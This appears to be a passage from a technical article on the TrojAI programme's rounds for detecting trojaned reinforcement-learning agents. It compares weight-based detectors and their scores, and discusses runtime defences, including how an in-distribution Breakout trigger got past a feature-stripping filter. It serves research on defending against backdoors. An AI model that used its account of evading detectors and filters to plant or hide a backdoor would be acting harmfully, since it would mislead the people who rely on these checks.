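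TrojAI models vary widely in size. NIST lists the networks in the first image round as Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet50, which all have millions of weights, while TrojAI's language models had up to 9 billion. Dividing total storage by the number of models gives an average of about 0.3 megabytes for a LavaWorld agent, 100 megabytes for a model from the first image round and 12.7 gigabytes for a model from the April 2024 language-model round. Randomized LavaWorld files average 69 megabytes, far more than the networks in the paper need. They may contain other training data, or the round may have used larger networks.

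### No repair round for agents

TrojAI also ran mitigation rounds, in which teams tried to remove a trojan without damaging the model. There was one for image classifiers in June 2024 and one for language models in October 2024, but none for agents. The programme's main measure was fidelity:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after)/A_before × C_after/C_before

Here A is how often the trigger works and C is performance on ordinary inputs. A repair that cuts A from 90% to 30% and C from 100% to 90% scores 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6. An agent's triggered and ordinary success rates correspond to A and C, so the measure itself did not rule out such a round.

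### Fewer example models

The first image round gave performers 1,000 labelled training models. Reese and colleagues write that the programme later made these sets smaller, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned model, to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of network from very little data. The October 2024 mitigation round for language models released two training models.

The staged release of Randomized LavaWorld in August 2023 was a compromise, and it began with a single example model. Majurski also announced a new leaderboard column showing which version of the training data was available when a team submitted its detector. Without it, nobody could have known whether a detector did better because of its method or because it had more examples to learn from. The public training set eventually grew to 222 models. In August 2025 NIST also issued a public record for the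 round's holdout set, so those models can no longer serve as a blind test.

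## What the detectors achieved

In each of the four agent rounds, at least one team's detector distinguished trojaned agents from clean ones almost perfectly. The best AUC was 1.0 in both lava rounds, 0.98 in Colorful Memory and 0.999 in Safety Gymnasium. Three of the methods have been published with scores on agents, and all three analyse the stored weights without running the agent.

### Three ways to analyse the weights

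The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) looks for shifts in the overall pattern of a network's weights. Its program computes summary statistics for each layer, or for each channel within a layer, including the smallest and largest weights, the mean, the spread, the skewness and several measures of overall magnitude. It can also compute singular values, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. ICSI trains an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on these numbers from labelled agents, and the classifier then estimates the probability that a new agent is poisoned. Reese and colleagues list a total running time of 616 seconds for LavaWorld, or about 2.6 seconds per agent for a set of 238.

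SRI International built a neural network that takes other networks as its input. The difficulty is that hidden neurons have no natural order. If an attacker swaps two neurons along with their connections, the agent behaves exactly as before, but many of its weights are now in different places. SRI wanted a detector whose answer wouldn't change. To see what that requires, take a function of three numbers with terms up to the second order:

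f = a + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

It has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If f has to give the same result for every ordering of the three numbers, all the b's must be equal. The c's can take only two values, c₀ where a number multiplies itself and c₁ where it multiplies a different one. That leaves

f = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

which has four coefficients however many inputs there are, and uses the inputs only through sums. SRI's detector works on the same principle. It applies the same operations to every item, averages over the items and processes the result further. For LavaWorld, the items were the agent's layers, and SRI described each one by 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues. The histograms ignore the order of the neurons and the averaging ignores the order of the layers. The output is again a probability.

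The third method comes from Peraton Labs and is the simplest. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, treat each weight as a separate feature and fit a logistic regression. They start with the network's tensors, the arrays that hold its weights, and keep the 25 that best separate clean from poisoned models on their own. They divide each tensor by its standard deviation so that differences in scale don't dominate. Next they rank the individual weights by |AUC − 0.5|, where the AUC comes from using that one weight as the whole detector, and keep the top 1,000. The probability that a model is poisoned is then

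p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x holds the 1,000 selected weights, and the regression learns w and b from labelled models.

Some versions of this method also sort the weights in each tensor by size, because separate training runs put similar neurons in different places. Sorting helped a great deal with image classifiers trained from random starting weights, raising the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers. It didn't help with the agents, although they also started from random weights. The method scored 1.00 on LavaWorld with or without sorting, and on Randomized LavaWorld it scored 0.87 with sorting and 0.89 without. Huster and colleagues don't explain this result. One guess is that the most informative weights are in places where the order is fixed, such as the last layer, which has one output for each of the agent's moves.

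### Scores on the lava rounds

The table gives AUC followed by cross-entropy. The linear method's ranges cover seven versions, and the last row is the best competing leaderboard entry that Huster and colleagues list.

| Method | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ICSI, weight statistics | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.95 / 0.23 |
| SRI, order-independent network | 0.98 / 0.20 | not given |
| Peraton Labs, linear method | 0.99–1.00 / 0.05–0.10 | 0.81–0.89 / 0.65–0.79 |
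| Best other entry | 1.0 / 0.07 | 1.0 / 0.06 |

On Randomized LavaWorld, the unsorted linear method ranks agents respectably, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy is 0.69, the same as a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. A few confident mistakes can produce this combination. Suppose a detector judges five poisoned and five clean agents, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 in nine cases. It gives the tenth agent, a clean one, a 0.999 probability of being poisoned. That agent ranks above all five poisoned ones, so 5 of the 25 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.80. The mistake adds 6.9 to the total cross-entropy, more than ten times as much as the other nine answers together, and brings the average to 0.74.

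### Which scores come from hidden models

The linear scores are leaderboard results on the sequestered test models, and SRI's also come from leaderboard submissions. The set of models that ICSI's results cover is not stated.

There is some reason to doubt that ICSI's Randomized LavaWorld score is a test result. Reese and colleagues separately analyzed the leaderboard submissions that met a default quality threshold. Five teams qualified in the Randomized LavaWorld round, but ICSI was not among them. A group of Colorful Memory detectors met the same threshold with an average AUC of 0.923 and an average cross-entropy of 0.453, so ICSI's AUC of 0.95 and cross-entropy of 0.23 should have passed easily. ICSI may have measured its score on the public models, or submitted too late for the analysis.

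### Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium

The main published scores for the last two rounds come from the same analysis. The table lists each team under its leaderboard name, with its average AUC and cross-entropy, and the number of qualifying detectors in brackets. The Trinity teams belong to SRI, and Perspecta is an earlier name for Peraton's laboratory.

| Team | Randomized LavaWorld | Colorful Memory | Safety Gymnasium |
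|---|---|---|---|
| PL-GIFT | 0.961 / 0.356 (1) | 0.964 / 0.387 (7) | none |
| Perspecta | 0.999 / 0.448 (6) | none | none |
| Perspecta-IUB | none | 0.923 / 0.453 (7) | 0.999 / 0.120 (1) |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | 0.999 / 0.128 (5) | 0.981 / 0.158 (1) | 0.983 / 0.170 (1) |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 0.979 / 0.261 (4) | 0.955 / 0.269 (1) | 0.960 / 0.266 (1) |
| TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU | 0.975 / 0.324 (3) | 0.950 / 0.335 (1) | 0.932 / 0.360 (5) |

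These averages exclude every submission that failed the threshold, so they describe the successful detectors rather than the typical attempt. The Randomized LavaWorld averages cover 296 models, which matches the size of the test set; the training set had 222.

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers is the most likely source of the 1.0 and 0.06 reported without a team name for Randomized LavaWorld, because its five detectors have by far the lowest average cross-entropy. The six Perspecta detectors ranked the agents just as well but assigned much less accurate probabilities. Their average cross-entropy was 0.448, the same as a detector would get if it gave every correct answer a probability of 64%.

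Reese and colleagues also counted how often the detectors classified each kind of agent correctly. Their counts give an accuracy of about 87% for Colorful Memory and just under 90% for Safety Gymnasium, so even with these selected detectors, a buyer would get a wrong answer for roughly one agent in eight or ten. Some agents were much harder to classify than others. Twelve of the 17 detectors misclassified one Colorful Memory agent, identifiable by its End Trigger pattern.

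They conclude from the Colorful Memory figures that a more reliable trojan is harder to detect. The detectors' verdicts were correct 84.6% of the time for agents with a 100% success rate in triggered episodes, and 89.5% of the time for the rest. But this division puts exactly 24 of the 48 agents in each group, and clean agents almost never perform the trojan behaviour, so it probably just separates the poisoned agents from the clean ones. If so, the detectors missed about 15% of trojans and raised false alarms on about 11% of clean agents, and the figures don't show whether a trojan's reliability affects detection.

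### The same methods on images and text

The agent rounds were easier than some others, but they were not the only easy ones. This table gives AUCs for the same three methods, using the unsorted linear version.

| Round | ICSI | SRI | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 0.95 | not given | 0.89 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | not given | 0.97 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | not given | 0.68 | 0.99 |
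| Object detection, 2022 | not given | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | not given | 0.52 |

The linear method did better on images and question answering than on Randomized LavaWorld, while SRI's method did far better on LavaWorld than on either kind of image model, so how hard a round seems depends a lot on the detector.

The 2023 object-detection round was difficult because its training and test models had different distributions and triggers, so a detector that had learned to recognize poisoned training models was of little use on the test models. The linear method was no better than guessing. One competing entry reached 0.93 with a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the trojan and so depends less on the test models resembling the training ones.

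Trojans were even harder to detect in language models. In the October 2024 round on instruction-following models, every submitted detector had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. In the Safety Gymnasium round that same month, qualifying detectors had an average AUC of 0.95. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when labelled examples are available, and that trigger inversion was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

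### Why the agents were easy to detect

Network size is the usual explanation. With the dataset and trigger type fixed, ICSI found that detection got worse as the networks got larger. A large network can produce the trojan behaviour through many tiny changes, while a small one needs bigger changes to fewer weights. In a text round, Huster and colleagues also found that their method did better on two smaller language models than on the larger RoBERTa. They suggest that a network with spare capacity can absorb a trojan without obvious damage. The LavaWorld agents are among the smallest networks in the programme, so this explanation fits them well.

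The Safety Gymnasium results only partly fit the size explanation. Detectors were right more often on shallower networks (94.7%) than on deeper ones (84.4%), which fits, but they were also right more often on wider networks (93.8%) than on narrower ones (85.3%), which does not. The final report gives margins of error of about 3 to 4 percentage points, but these treat eight detectors' verdicts on the same agent as independent observations. With only 80 agents, the real uncertainty is larger.

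The number of labelled examples also matters, at least for the linear method, which generally needs about 50 models of the same architecture. LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld each had more than 200 training models across two architectures. An earlier text round had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and the method did poorly there until Huster and colleagues added models from the released test set. But the number of examples can't fully explain the results. One detector reached 0.98 on Colorful Memory, which had 48 training models in total. The linear method did clearly worse on Randomized LavaWorld than on LavaWorld, even though Randomized LavaWorld had nearly as many examples.

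LavaWorld's trigger may also have made detection easier. A poisoned agent trains partly on observations with far larger values than normal. Larger inputs produce larger corrections to the first layer's weights, so this training could leave marks there that a clean agent wouldn't have. This is an inference from how neural networks learn, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

Ashcraft and Karra expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect. As they predicted, the linear method's score fell from 1.00 on LavaWorld to 0.89 on Randomized LavaWorld, and ICSI's fell from 0.99 to 0.95, although the best entry still scored 1.0. The comparison is weak evidence because the task, the training and probably the reliability of the trojans changed along with the trigger.

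More troubling, the detectors may have been responding to signs of unusual training rather than to the trojan itself. Ashcraft and Karra point out that planting a trojan is a form of multitask learning. Training a classifier only on clean and poisoned agents does not teach it to distinguish a trojan from any other second task.

In Colorful Memory, detectors were right 94.9% of the time on the eight agents that earned an average reward below 0.915 in ordinary episodes, and 85.4% of the time on the other forty. In APL's published experiments, clean agents earned less than poisoned ones. If the test agents were similar, those eight were probably nearly all clean. The detectors may have recognised them because these agents had trained less thoroughly, but eight agents are too few to be sure.

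Huster and colleagues trained clothing-image classifiers with two different triggers, fitted their detector on models with one trigger, and tested it on models with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0, so the detector had learned something common to poisoned models rather than the mark of one trigger. But both groups of poisoned models had also learned a second task, so the detector may have been picking up two-task training rather than a trojan. Distinguishing the two would require a control group of clean agents trained for just as long on two harmless tasks.

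If the detectors do rely on signs of two-task training, their scores within the competition are still valid. However, the detectors could give a buyer false alarms, because many legitimate agents learn several tasks.

### Detection by running the agent

In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) look for discrepancies in how an agent's policy evaluates observations when it chooses an action. Their method uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They report that it detected poisoned agents in the TrojAI benchmarks even after a change of environment or network architecture. If that result holds up, it partly answers the objection that detectors only learn the quirks of one training set.

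Researchers outside the programme have also worked on the problem. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Reese cites a presentation at a Black Hat security conference by the Alan Turing Institute, which he says used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning models. The presentation was probably *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).

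The institute's paper from the same year, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, uses the lava environment from Ashcraft and Karra's 2021 paper, with two agents trained for the study, one clean and one poisoned. It doesn't report using the agents that TrojAI released. On this evidence, the institute borrowed the environment's design but not the programme's data, although the talk may have drawn on more.

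Their defence is meant to detect the trigger while the agent runs. They recorded the activity of 64 neurons in the policy network over 10,000 clean episodes and set a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In a new episode, the program counts how often activity falls outside these ranges and raises an alarm if the count is too high. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes, with false alarms in 3% of clean ones. The highest AUC was 0.98, but it isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores because it measures how well the program separates triggered episodes from clean ones, not poisoned agents from clean ones.

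The method is attractive because a user needs only the suspect agent and a clean environment. The paper objects that TrojAI's detectors need many trained models, which an ordinary user of a self-driving car, for example, could not produce. Its own evidence is much narrower, covering one poisoned agent in one environment, and the headline figures are the best from nine sets of ranges and 80 alarm levels. A 3% false-alarm rate is also high when triggers are rare. If one episode in a thousand contains the trigger, the program would raise about 30 false alarms for each real one.

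The paper also tests an existing defence that strips unfamiliar features from each observation before the agent sees it. In the Atari game Breakout, this removed a white square in the corner of the screen but failed against a trigger made from a missing tile in the wall of bricks. The authors call the missing tile in-distribution because it looks like part of the game, though they say the game's mechanics would never produce it. By Ashcraft and Karra's definition, it would be out-of-distribution. The trigger therefore got past the filter because it resembled ordinary scenes, regardless of whether the game could produce it.
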